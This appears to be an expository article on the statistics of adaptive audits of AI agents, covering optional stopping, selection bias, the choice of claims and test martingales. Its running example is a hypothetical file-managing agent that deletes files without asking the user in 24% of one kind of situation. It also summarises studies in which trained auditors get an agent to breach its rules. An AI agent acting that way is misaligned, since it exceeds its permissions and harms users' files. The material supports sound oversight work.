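# Adaptive audits of neural agents and the martingale guarantee under optional stopping

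## How neural agents act and why adaptive audits defeat ordinary tests

An adaptive audit is a test of an AI agent in which the auditor uses the results so far to choose each test situation and decide when to stop. Auditors work this way because an agent's failures often cluster in a few kinds of situation, and every trial takes computing time, money or an expert's attention. An ordinary significance test limits how often an auditor will reject an agent that is within bounds, but only if the auditor fixed the plan before seeing any results. If the auditor adapts the plan to the results, the real rate of false alarms can be several times the nominal rate. Statisticians have methods that allow for such adaptation. They rely on martingales, which are random processes that model a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and on an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939.

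Testing a neural agent requires statistics because the agent may follow a rule on one run and break it on the next, even when given the same request and files. A conventional program usually returns the same output for the same input, so one passing check is usually enough for that input.

### One token, one action at a time

A *neural agent* is a neural network that acts in steps, drawing each action from a probability distribution that depends on everything it has seen and done so far. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer string. In plain text generation nothing else happens between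 draws, so *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats it as a decision process with deterministic transitions, meaning that the next state is the old text plus the new token.

An agent wraps a second loop around this one. The tokens build up into a complete action, such as a command to a tool or a message to the user. The tool runs, its result is added to the text the model reads, and the model starts on the next action. *CAPO* (2026) makes explicit that the environment advances once per complete action, not once per token. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) separates the generated tokens, which may include reasoning and formatting, from the executable command that a parser extracts from them. Many different strings can produce the same command, so the probability of the command is the sum of their probabilities.

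Some notation makes the structure easier to see. Let $o_0$ be the task, $a_j$ the agent's action at step $j$, and $o_{j+1}$ what the environment returns. Write $c_j = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, o_j)$ for the context, meaning everything in front of the agent when it produces action $j$, and $\theta$ for the weights of the network. If the action consists of the tokens $a_{j,1}, \dots, a_{j,L_j}$, its probability is

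$$\pi_\theta(a_j \mid c_j) = \prod_{i=1}^{L_j} \pi_\theta(a_{j,i} \mid c_j, a_{j,1}, \dots, a_{j,i-1}).$$

A whole run, from the task to the last action $a_J$, is a trajectory $z$. Its probability is again a product, this time of two sorts of factor:

$$P(z \mid o_0) = \underbrace{\prod_{j=0}^{J} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid c_j)}_{\text{agent}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{j=0}^{J-1} P_{\text{env}}(o_{j+1} \mid c_j, a_j)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

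*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets up its training problem with this split, and notes that the environment's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$. In training, changing the weights therefore changes only the agent's factors. But any violation rate that an audit measures depends on both products, so a new version of a tool, or a simulated user that behaves differently, can shift the rate even if the weights stay the same.

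Nothing in the formula makes the steps independent. An early action changes the context for every later one, sometimes drastically. Take an agent that manages files and must ask the user before deleting anything. Suppose that in some situation it starts by listing the folder in 80% of runs and by searching for duplicates in the other 20%. After listing, it goes on to delete without asking in 0.5% of cases; after searching, in 3%. The chance of a violation is then

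$$0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.03 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. In general, the violation rate $p(x)$ of a situation $x$ is the total probability of all the trajectories from $x$ that break the rule. Small probabilities can add up to a large rate when episodes are long: if every step of a big clean-up job carries a 1% chance of an unapproved deletion, then over 27 steps the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{27}$, about 24%.

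An auditor usually can't eliminate the randomness in a model's output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the model should always take the most probable token. But *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that the chat services through which outsiders reach most models remain non-deterministic even at that setting. An agent that users will meet at a higher temperature should probably be audited at that temperature too. Because the results depend partly on chance, one clean run is weak evidence.

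### Time within an episode and time across episodes

An *episode* is one run of the agent, from a reset state to its end. Within an episode, the agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which depends on the ones before. The auditor runs a sequence of episodes and learns something from each.

There is useful statistical work both on monitoring single episodes and on auditing many. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors a single episode as it unfolds. A second model scores each action, and the method raises an alarm as soon as the scores suggest that the task will end in failure. Because nobody knows the episode's length beforehand, the cap on false alarms must hold however many actions the episode takes. An audit, in the sense used here, examines finished episodes and measures how often episodes of some kind end with a broken rule.

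For the purposes of a test, an auditor without access to the weights observes only time across episodes, as a sequence of scored results, one per episode. The auditor may read an episode's transcript afterwards, but the transcript contains only one draw from each of the agent's distributions, so the auditor cannot compute any factor $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid c_j)$ from it.

In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) assume that the auditor knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The auditor can then reweight logs from an older system to estimate how the new one would perform, and focus the trials on the states that the logs cover badly. This assumption is natural for some driving and game-playing systems, but it usually fails for a commercial agent that the auditor can reach only through a chat window.

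In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to the file-managing agent. They train a small language model to play the customer of a flight-booking agent and to find breaches of 20 operating rules, one of which requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. The auditing model has access only to the public side of the conversation, not to the agent's weights, hidden instructions or database. Separate checking software scores the complete record of each episode, including hidden tool calls. In the factorisation, the messages that the auditor writes during an episode belong among the environment's factors, alongside the tools, so they do not mix the two clocks.

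If the weights stay fixed and each episode resets the agent to the same clean state, then an episode in situation $x$ produces a violation with probability $p(x)$, whatever happened in earlier episodes. This probability already accounts for any dependence between steps within the episode. The result fails if the agent carries memories from one episode to the next, or if the provider swaps the model partway through the audit without disclosing it.

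### The audit loop

The auditor's side of the process is a loop. At round $t$:

1. The auditor looks at the *history* $H_{t-1}$: all earlier probes and outcomes, together with any random numbers the auditor has drawn.
2. In the light of it, the auditor chooses the next *probe* $X_t$, the situation or prompt to put to the agent.
3. The agent runs one episode on that probe from a reset state.
4. A scorer turns the episode into an *outcome* $Y_t$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none.
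5. The auditor adds the probe and the outcome to the history and decides whether to go on.

Probability theory has exact terms for what an auditor may do in this loop, and *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The growing history is a *filtration*, a record that only gains information. A quantity is *predictable* if the history $H_{t-1}$ fixes its value before the outcome $Y_t$ arrives. The choice of probe is predictable once the history includes any random draw used to pick it. An auditor who ran an episode, disliked the result and swapped in another probe for the same round would violate predictability.

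A *stopping time* is a rule for ending the audit that uses only the history so far, so at every $t$, $H_t$ alone determines whether the audit is over. "Stop after 50 episodes" and "stop at the third violation, or when the budget runs out" are both stopping times. "Stop at the point where the violation rate was highest" is not, because an auditor can identify that point only in hindsight. *Optional stopping* is the freedom to use any stopping time.

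An auditor may also act on a hunch rather than a formal rule, for example by abandoning a line of attack because a transcript looked odd. Ramdas and Wang allow for this by letting the filtration include personal judgement formed after seeing data. The auditor must still make the decision before the next outcome.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim the auditor gathers evidence against, such as the claim that the agent's violation rate in some kind of situation is at most 5%. The *error level*, written $\alpha$, is the largest probability the auditor will accept of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

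### A file-managing agent with one bad corner

From here on, the file-managing agent has fixed numbers. It must ask before deleting. The auditor sorts the situations it meets in real use into four kinds:

| Kind of situation | Share of real use | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 24% |

The auditor knows the shares but not the violation rates. The tolerated violation rate, which is a standard for the agent, is 5%. The error level, which is a standard for the test, also happens to be 5%.

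Weighted by use, this agent breaks its rule in 3.3% of episodes, and 2.4 of those 3.3 points come from D. An auditor who draws 20 situations at random from real use has a 51% chance of seeing no violation. If all 20 episodes come from D, that chance falls to 0.4%. So an auditor who notices early trouble in D and keeps testing there will discover the problem far sooner than one who samples at random.

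The flight-booking study supports this with evidence from a real system. Fifty scenarios drawn at random from the test set exposed breaches of only one of the 20 rules, while the best trained auditor found breaches of 12 with the same number of scenarios and the same frozen agent. A language model judged four of the 20 rules, which leaves some doubt about the results. But when Mishra and colleagues re-scored the episodes with purely mechanical checks, their learned auditors still found breaches of 55% of the rules, against 5% for a fixed suite of scripted tests. These figures show how many rules each method got the agent to break, not how often the agent breaks them in use.

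In an ordinary test, the auditor decides in advance to run exactly 20 episodes in D and count the violations. The null hypothesis is that D's violation rate is at most 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, three or more violations would occur with probability 7.5%, which is too high, and four or more with probability 1.6%. So the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if there are four or more violations. False rejections are even less likely at rates below 5%. At D's actual rate of 24%, the test rejects the null hypothesis 74% of the time.

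That test is sound, but it depends on the auditor choosing the number 20 and the letter D before seeing any results. An adaptive auditor chooses neither in advance.

### Repeated looking

Few people who run a long experiment can resist checking how it is going. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976), a guide for medical researchers, says that only an investigator with "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records" would resist. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about rules for stopping early, 22 had none.

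Each look is a fresh opportunity for a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, worked out how fast the opportunities add up. They wanted to know, among other things, how likely a nominally significant result is within the first 50 tests, and whether the effect becomes noticeable only after a very large number of them. It becomes noticeable almost at once. Pocock gives these rates for a test at the 5% level, with two treatments that are in truth equally good and a normally distributed response:

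| Number of looks | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The increase slows down because successive looks share most of their data. Ten independent tests would give 40%, not 19%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error rate rises more slowly at first with repeated looks. Counts are whole numbers, so a 5% test on them usually has an actual error rate below 5%, as with the 1.6% above. When the true rate is one half, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* lists an error rate of 5.5% after ten looks and 22.7% after a hundred. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s*, a 2014 blog post from Statistics in Seattle, re-creates the 1969 binomial table by simulation and gets 5.7% and 22.7%.

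The same calculation works for the file audit. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and D's rate is exactly 5%. After every episode the auditor computes the p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of at least as many violations as have occurred, and stops to reject as soon as it is 5% or lower. This means rejecting on one violation in the first episode, two within the first seven, three within the first sixteen, four within the first twenty-eight, and so on. The auditor will then reject within 20 episodes with probability 10.4%, compared with 1.6% for a single test at the end, and within 50 episodes with probability 14.5%. A good part of this error comes from the first episode, where a single violation has a p-value of exactly 5% and ends the audit. No sensible auditor would stop there, but one who starts looking at the second episode still has error rates of 7.0% within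 20 episodes and 11.4% within 50.

Optional stopping biases estimates as well as tests. Suppose an auditor stops at the first violation and estimates the violation rate as one divided by the number of episodes run. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate averages 15.8%.

If the auditor never has to stop, a false rejection is certain. However favourable to the agent the results have been at any point, there is a later look so far ahead that the new outcomes will far outweigh the old ones. By then the test behaves almost as if it had only the new data, so it rejects with a probability close to 5%, and at least 4% if the look is late enough. If it does not reject, there is another look far enough ahead for the same to happen again. The chance of getting through $k$ such looks without a rejection is at most $0.96^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. An auditor who checks after every episode makes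 all of these looks and many more.

In symbols, let $P_n$ be the p-value after $n$ episodes and $\tau$ the first moment at which it falls to $\alpha$ or below. An ordinary test comes with the guarantee

$$P(P_n \le \alpha) \le \alpha \quad \text{for each fixed } n,$$

and yet $P(P_\tau \le \alpha)$ can equal 1. Ramdas and Wang use an old name for the practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

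The chance of a false rejection approaches one extremely slowly, because the looks in the argument have to be spaced further and further apart. In Pocock's table, a thousand looks raise the error only to 53%. The chance also approaches one only if the agent's true rate exactly equals the tolerated rate. If the true rate is 1%, as in kinds A to C, the violations fall steadily behind what a 5% rate would produce, and the chance of ever rejecting stays below one. This helps the auditor little, because the auditor does not know the rate and needs an error level that holds for every agent within the limit, including those exactly at it.

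### Choosing after seeing

The other decision in the ordinary test was the choice of D. Suppose there are 20 kinds of probe rather than four. The auditor runs each kind 20 times, for 400 episodes in total, and looks at the results only at the end, so repeated looking has no effect. Every kind has a true violation rate of exactly 5%, so the agent is within its limit on all of them.

For any one kind, the probability of four or more violations is 1.6%, but the auditor will report whichever kind looks worst. The chance that none of the 20 kinds reaches four is $0.984^{20}$, about 0.73, so the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The auditor might then write that the agent deleted without asking in four of 20 episodes of this kind, with a p-value of 1.6%. Both numbers would be correct, but the conclusion would be wrong. If the test for each kind used the full 5% false-alarm limit, the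 chance of at least one false alarm would rise to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Even the four kinds in the running example would exceed the limit, since if each had a violation rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 6.2%.

Selection has the same effect whether or not the auditor intended it. If an auditor tries several prompts, then tests only the one that seems promising and counts its early results, the auditor has in effect tested the others too. Automated auditors select by design. Mishra and colleagues train their auditing model by rewarding it for finding violations, which makes it good at finding them but also means that the share of violations among its episodes does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

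In a real adaptive audit, both problems occur together. Suppose the auditor of the 20 kinds also checks each one after every episode and stops at the first p-value of 5% or lower. With up to 20 episodes per kind, each kind has the 10.4% chance of a false accusation given earlier, so the chance of at least one across all 20 is 89%. That chance is 77% if the auditor ignores the first episode of each kind. Watching the results, following up on what looks bad, and stopping once the case seems made all look like reasonable practice.

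### What a guarantee has to survive

Each of these failures has established corrections when it occurs alone, which use stricter thresholds for a planned number of looks or a listed number of comparisons. These corrections require knowing that number in advance, and an adaptive auditor usually doesn't. People think of new kinds of probe in the middle of an audit, and the budget may grow if early results look alarming. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe the general case, in which an auditing strategy is a function from the past to the next thing to test, and nobody has to write that function down in advance.

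The requirement then concerns the audit as a whole and no longer any single look. For every agent that satisfies the null hypothesis,

$$P(\text{the audit ever rejects}) \le \alpha,$$

and this has to hold for every predictable way of choosing probes and every stopping time. The word "ever" does most of the work. If the probability of a rejection at any point, over an audit of unlimited length, is at most 5%, then an auditor who looks after each episode gains no extra opportunities for a false alarm, and neither does one who stops on a whim. Ramdas and Wang call a procedure with this property a level-$\alpha$ sequential test. Choosing where to look has to be harmless in the same way: following up the worst-looking kind may speed up the discovery of a real fault, but it must not manufacture one.

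The auditor also has to derive the bound without the agent's factors in the trajectory product, using only a sequence of zeros and ones. Zhou and colleagues observe that practitioners often work with as few as 10 to 50 test cases. Large-sample approximations are unreliable at that size, so the bound has to be exact.

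## Stating a claim that an adaptive audit can test

An adaptive auditor can choose the next probe and stop at any time, but must fix the claim before the first outcome that counts toward the test. The 5% limit on false rejections applies to one specific null hypothesis. An auditor who picks the hypothesis to suit the results can nearly always find one to reject.

In the ordinary test of 20 episodes in D, three violations are too few to reject a limit of 5%. If the auditor lowers the limit to 4% after seeing them, the p-value falls to 4.4%, and the same three violations are enough to reject. Even one violation in 20 is enough to reject a limit of 0.25%.

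Besides the limit, the auditor has to specify in the claim which situations it covers, what the scorer counts as a violation, and which version of the agent is under test, with which tools and settings. For some claims, the auditor also has to state how often each situation occurs in real use.

A limit can be hard to justify in advance. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, discuss this problem for studies that try to show that an effect is negligible. Regulators of clinical trials expect researchers to set the margin for "negligible" beforehand, but Koobs and Koning would rather have researchers report the smallest margin that the data support, as an upper confidence bound. For instance, an auditor who planned exactly 20 episodes in A and saw no violation could report with 95% confidence that A's rate is below 13.9%. The auditor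 has to choose the 95% in advance, but not the 13.9%. Computing bounds at several confidence levels and keeping the most attractive one breaks the guarantee, unless the auditor builds the bounds from e-values, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

### Four claims

The claim covers a set of probes $\mathcal{X}$, and $p(x)$ is, as before, the violation rate on probe $x$. The *target distribution* $\mu$ gives the frequency of each situation in the kind of use that concerns the auditor.

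The strictest claim is that the agent stays within the limit on every probe:

$$p(x) \le q \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Rejecting the every-probe claim establishes that at least one of these probes has a violation rate above $q$, but not which one. An auditor who wants to name D in the verdict has to test the narrower claim that D's rate is at most 5%, and choose D before running the episodes used in that test. The every-probe claim works best for a short list of situations. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains everything a user could type, the claim is almost certainly false for any current agent, and the auditor learns very little from rejecting it.

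A more forgiving claim ignores pockets of failure that are rare enough. It covers only subgroups $S$ that make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs:

$$p(S) = E_\mu[\,p(X) \mid X \in S\,] \le q \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } \mu(S) \ge \varepsilon.$$

Rejecting this one establishes that the agent fails too often in some sizeable part of its use. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show how to find the worst such subgroup when the rates are known: sort the situations from worst to best and average over the first share $\varepsilon$. Finance calls this tail average the conditional value-at-risk. For the file-managing agent, if a subgroup may include part of a kind, the average for any $\varepsilon$ of at least 10% is

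$$W_\varepsilon = \frac{0.10 \times 0.24 + (\varepsilon - 0.10) \times 0.01}{\varepsilon}.$$

This gives 24% for $\varepsilon = 10\%$, 12.5% for 20% and 5.6% for 50%. The figure falls to the tolerated 5% only at $\varepsilon = 57.5\%$, so the claim is false for every smaller share. Li and colleagues recommend reporting this crossing point when people cannot agree on $\varepsilon$. Where there is a natural choice of $\varepsilon$, they use the size of the smallest group that matters. In their example of a model that predicts drug doses, the least common combination of race and an age of 50 or over made up 5% of the patients, so they set $\varepsilon$ at 5%.

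At $\varepsilon = 100\%$ the only subgroup left is the whole of real use, and the claim is about the average:

$$\bar p = \sum_{x} \mu(x)\, p(x) \le c.$$

Rejecting the average claim establishes that the agent breaks the rule too often in the mix of situations that $\mu$ describes. If all three claims use the same limit, the every-probe claim implies the subgroup claim, which implies the average claim. Rejecting the average claim therefore also rejects the other two, but rejecting the every-probe claim does not settle whether the average claim is true.

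An auditor may also have a trusted earlier version of the agent to compare with, and no absolute limit in mind. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, feed the same stream of prompts to a reference model and to a possibly altered one, and score each answer for some behaviour such as toxicity. Their null hypothesis is

$$D(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{new}}) \le \delta,$$

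where $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the distributions of the scores and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The distance $D$ is the largest gap in average output that any neural network from a fixed class can produce between the two sets of scores. When the scores are only 0 or 1, it is proportional to the difference between the two violation rates.

A rejection here establishes that behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance on that stream of prompts, but the change may be an improvement. The agent may also be unsafe even if the null hypothesis is true, because the reference may have the same fault. Suppose the previous version of the file-managing agent had a 1% violation rate in all four kinds. On prompts in the same proportions as real use, the new version's rate is 2.3 percentage points higher, which exceeds a tolerance of one point but not a tolerance of three. On prompts from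 D alone, the difference is 23 points.

### Null hypotheses for "fail" and for "pass"

A test limits the probability of one mistake, rejecting a true null hypothesis. A "fail" verdict is a mistake if the agent satisfies the claim, so the null hypothesis for "fail" is that it does. A "pass" verdict is a mistake if the agent violates the claim, so the null hypothesis for "pass" has to be that it violates the claim. Failing to reject the null hypothesis for "fail" is not enough to pass the agent, because the audit may have run too few episodes or run them in the wrong places.

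With $q$ and $c$ both at 5%, the hypotheses and the truth about the example are as follows.

| Claim | Null hypothesis for "fail" | Null hypothesis for "pass" | Is the claim true in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every probe | $p(x) \le q$ for all $x$ | $p(x) > q$ for some $x$ | No, because of D |
| Every large subgroup | $p(S) \le q$ for all $S$ with $\mu(S) \ge \varepsilon$ | $p(S) > q$ for some such $S$ | No, for any $\varepsilon$ below 57.5% |
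| Average | $\bar p \le c$ | $\bar p > c$ | Yes, at 3.3% |
| Like the reference | $D \le \delta$ | $D > \delta$ | No, for a tolerance of one point |

A correct auditor could therefore fail this agent on a claim about every situation and pass it on a claim about the average. Both verdicts would be right, so a report that gave only one of them, without stating the claim tested, would mislead readers.

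Passing an agent on the every-probe claim usually takes much more work than failing it, because the auditor has to rule out an excessive violation rate everywhere instead of finding one somewhere. If the claim covers just the four kinds, the auditor can plan 59 episodes in each and pass the agent if there are no violations. A kind with a true violation rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of producing no violations in 59 episodes. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running four tests, because a false pass would require no violations in whichever kind is over the limit. The plan takes 236 episodes in total, and even a kind with a true rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of producing no violations. The same approach won't work for an open-ended set of prompts.

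The average is easier to pass in principle, but 3.3% is close to 5%, so an auditor would need roughly 900 episodes (by the usual normal approximation), drawn at random from real use, for an 80% chance of passing this agent.

Richter and colleagues' test can only establish a change. To establish that the new agent behaves like the old one, the auditor would have to reject the hypothesis that the distance is above the tolerance, the form of null hypothesis that Koobs and Koning study. The tolerance must then be greater than zero, since no finite number of episodes can show that two agents are exactly alike.

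### Bounding each outcome given the history

An auditor who chooses probes in the light of earlier outcomes needs a null hypothesis that restricts each new outcome in the light of them too. For a "fail" verdict on the every-probe claim, it is

$$P(Y_t = 1 \mid H_{t-1}, X_t) \le q \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, gives a general definition of hypotheses of this form, which take a constraint on the mean of a single outcome and impose it on every outcome given all the earlier ones. For an outcome of 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a violation. The form also works for passes as well as violations. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of an event, given the history, is at least a fixed level.

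Requiring only that $P(Y_t = 1) \le q$ when averaged over histories would be too weak. A violation could then be impossible after most histories and certain after a few, as when one hidden random draw decides all the outcomes. An auditor who gave extra weight to the next outcome after those few histories could reject a true claim far too often.

The conditional bound does not require independent outcomes. Earlier outcomes may affect later ones in any way, provided that the probability of a violation given the past never rises above $q$. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this for systems of several cooperating agents. In 6,000 of its trial missions, one agent handed its work to a second agent running the same model. The two agents failed 39% and 37% of the missions, and both failed in 36.3%, whereas independent failures would have coincided in only 14.6%.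 Multiplying the separate rates therefore gives the wrong reliability for such a pair, but an auditor who scores each mission as a whole needs only a bound on the probability that the mission fails, given the past.

Whether a claim about the agent implies the conditional bound depends on how the auditor picks the probes. If the agent doesn't change and resets between episodes, its rate on probe $x$ is $p(x)$ after any history. Under the every-probe claim, $p(x) \le q$ for every $x$, so the bound holds whichever probe the auditor picks next.

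The average claim offers no such protection. An auditor who concentrates on D after early violations will face a 24% chance of a violation in every round, so a test that treats 5% as the ceiling will soon reject the claim, even though it is true for the file-managing agent. To test an average adaptively, the auditor must know how likely each probe was to be selected and reweight the outcomes accordingly. The reference claim has the same problem, because its distance is defined for a particular stream of prompts.

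Rejecting the conditional bound shows that the violation probability was above 5% in some round, but it does not measure the rate in ordinary use. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who beats a rival by 0.1 points every Sunday and loses by a full point on every other day. A powerful test will reject the "strong" null hypothesis that the forecaster is no better than the rival on any day, although the rival is much better overall. The "weak" null hypothesis, that the forecaster is no better on average so far, is true. In the audit, D corresponds to Sunday. Testing a weak null hypothesis would not measure the rate in ordinary use either, because it would average over the probes that the auditor chose, and an adaptive auditor chooses too many from D.

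"Pass" verdicts are similarly limited. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis that the violation probability is above $q$ in every round can conclude only that it was at or below $q in at least one round. If the auditor draws every episode in the same way from one kind of situation and the agent does not change, the conclusion covers every round, because all rounds then have the same violation probability.

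### The model's null hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues base their framework for adaptive audits on the subgroup claim and test two opposing null hypotheses. They score successes, so their threshold is a minimum success rate. A threshold of 95% in their framework corresponds to a violation limit of $q = 5\%$ here, and a subgroup "below the threshold" has a violation rate above $q$.

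The *model's null hypothesis* is the subgroup claim that no subgroup with a share of at least $\varepsilon$ has a violation rate above $q$. The agent fails the audit if the test rejects this hypothesis.

The *auditor's null hypothesis* concerns the audit. Let $S_t$ be the subgroup, again with a share of at least $\varepsilon$, that the auditor selects in round $t$, and let $m$ be a budget of rounds for finding a failure. The hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups within the budget:

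$$\text{there is a } \tau \le m \text{ such that } p(S_t) > q \text{ for every } t \ge \tau.$$

Since $\tau$ can equal $m$, this means that every subgroup selected from round $m$ onwards is failing. If we reject it, the agent has passed this particular audit.

Before round $m$, no test can reject the auditor's null hypothesis, and so clear the agent, with probability above $\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues prove this by comparing two auditors who select the same subgroups until round $m$, after which only one settles on a failing subgroup. Their earlier results have the same distribution, so a test must clear the agent early equally often in both audits. The error level caps that probability at $\alpha$ in the audit that settles on a failure, so the cap applies to the other audit too. The auditor starts counting evidence for a pass at round $m$, but the audit need not pause or freeze its strategy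 there. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger $m$ where failures would be rare or have serious consequences, or setting $m$ to the number of cases a typical user might try.

In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the two hypotheses can come out in three ways:

| Situation | Model's null hypothesis | Auditor's null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor settles on D by round $m$ | False | True |
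| The auditor never leaves A | False | False |
| The developer has repaired D, so no subgroup fails | True | False |

The two hypotheses cannot both be true, because an auditor can settle on a failing subgroup only if there is one. Zhou and colleagues can therefore run both tests at the full 5% level without correcting for testing twice. But both hypotheses can be false, as the auditor who never leaves A shows. That auditor can correctly report a pass for an agent that deletes files without asking in 24% of D's episodes. The pass reflects a weak audit, and it is evidence about the agent only to the extent that the auditor would have found a failure if there were one. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

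### Random draws and hand-picked prompts

In each round of this framework, the auditor selects a subgroup and must then draw the input from it at random, in proportion to how often each input occurs in real use. The draw must be random because the rate $p(S)$ is an average over the whole subgroup, and a single prompt chosen by hand may be far from typical.

Suppose the developer has repaired D, so that all four kinds have a violation rate of 1%. In A, C and D, every situation has that rate. In B, all the violations come from one odd request, on which the agent always deletes without asking. This request makes up 1% of B and therefore 0.3% of real use. The worst subgroup with a 10% share consists of the odd request and ordinary situations that make up another 9.7% of real use and have a 1% violation rate. The subgroup's violation rate is about 4%, so the subgroup claim is true. But an auditor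 who discovers the odd request and tries it five times will see five violations. Under a 5% rate, the chance of that is about three in ten million, so any reasonable test will reject the claim.

The five violations refute a different claim, that the agent stays within 5% on every probe. An auditor who plans to write prompts by hand should therefore adopt that claim from the start or draw prompts at random instead.

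For the subgroup claim, the conditional bound has to be

$$P(Y_t = 1 \mid H_{t-1}, S_t) \le q,$$

with the subgroup $S_t$ in the condition and not the prompt $X_t$. Once the auditor has seen the prompt, the probability of a violation is $p(X_t)$, which can be anything. So the auditor must decide how much weight the next outcome will carry before looking at the drawn prompt, and may not throw a prompt back because it looks too easy. Redrawing until a nasty one comes up is hand-picking by another route.

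One of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues seems to violate this condition, because its auditor usually picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This could not cause false alarms for the simulated model without failures, since every question met the threshold, but it could for a model with rare bad prompts inside good subgroups.

An auditor who has a log of real requests can easily draw test cases from it at random. Often there is no log because the product is new, and a person or a language model has to make up the test cases. Zhou and colleagues explain in an appendix that the auditor would then need assurance that the chosen subgroup is large enough, and a way to generate inputs in the proportions in which they occur within it. They think the auditor could plausibly judge the subgroup's size from prior knowledge. Whether the proportions are right depends on how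 good the generator is, which an auditor usually cannot check.

Their advice is to state the claim in terms of the generator actually used. If $\nu_S$ is the distribution of the prompts that it produces for subgroup $S$, the audit tests whether

$$E_{X \sim \nu_S}[\,p(X)\,] \le q$$

for the subgroups in question. If a language model writes the requests for kind D, a rejection shows that the agent fails too often on some family of requests that the language model writes. That family may be rarer in real use than $\varepsilon$. If the auditor does not reject, the audit has found no failure in the generator's version of real use, where requests that people often make may hardly appear. A pass needs the same qualification, because the auditor's null hypothesis then concerns subgroups of generated prompts as well.

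## Turning outcomes into evidence with a test martingale

An auditor can test a limit on the violation rate by betting against it. Suppose the claim is that each episode has at most a 5% chance of ending in a violation, given everything that happened before it. If the claim is true, a ticket that pays 20 times its price after a violation and nothing otherwise returns, on average, at most its price. If an auditor who reinvests the winnings each round still turns one unit into 20, either the auditor was very lucky or the claim is false. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this approach "testing by betting". The bets are hypothetical. The auditor only tracks the capital they would have produced, and a large value is strong evidence against the claim.

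### The capital and the bet

The auditor starts with capital $M_0 = 1$. Before each outcome the auditor chooses a number $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/q$, called the *bet*. After the outcome, the capital becomes

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - q)\bigr).$$

A violation multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda_t(1-q)$, which is a gain. An episode without a violation multiplies it by $1 - \lambda_t q$, which is a loss. With $\lambda_t = 0$ the auditor sits the round out. With $\lambda_t = 1/q$ the auditor stakes everything, and one compliant episode reduces the capital to zero for good. A bet above $1/q$ could push the capital below zero. A bet below zero would win money from an agent that violates less often than the limit, and such an agent satisfies the claim. (A pass verdict needs bets in that direction.)

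The bet must be predictable, so the auditor chooses it before seeing $Y_t$. It may depend on the whole history and on the next probe, which lets the auditor bet heavily in D and lightly in A. Under the subgroup claim, the bet may depend on the selected subgroup but not on the prompt drawn from that subgroup.

If the null hypothesis is true, the expected capital never rises. Once the auditor knows the history and the next probe, $M_{t-1}$ and $\lambda_t$ are plain numbers and only $Y_t$ is random, so

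$$E[M_t \mid H_{t-1}, X_t] = M_{t-1}\Bigl(1 + \lambda_t\bigl(P(Y_t = 1 \mid H_{t-1}, X_t) - q\bigr)\Bigr) \le M_{t-1}.$$

The inequality holds because $\lambda_t$ is at least zero and, under the null hypothesis, the conditional violation probability is at most $q$. The argument does not require independent outcomes, a large number of episodes or a written rule for choosing probes.

A process with this property that starts at 1 and never becomes negative is a *test supermartingale*. If the expected capital stays constant, it is a *test martingale*, though people often use that name for both.

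For the file-managing agent, suppose the auditor tests the claim about D with $q = 0.05$ and bets $\lambda = 4$ on every episode. Each violation then multiplies the capital by 4.8, and each compliant episode multiplies it by 0.8.

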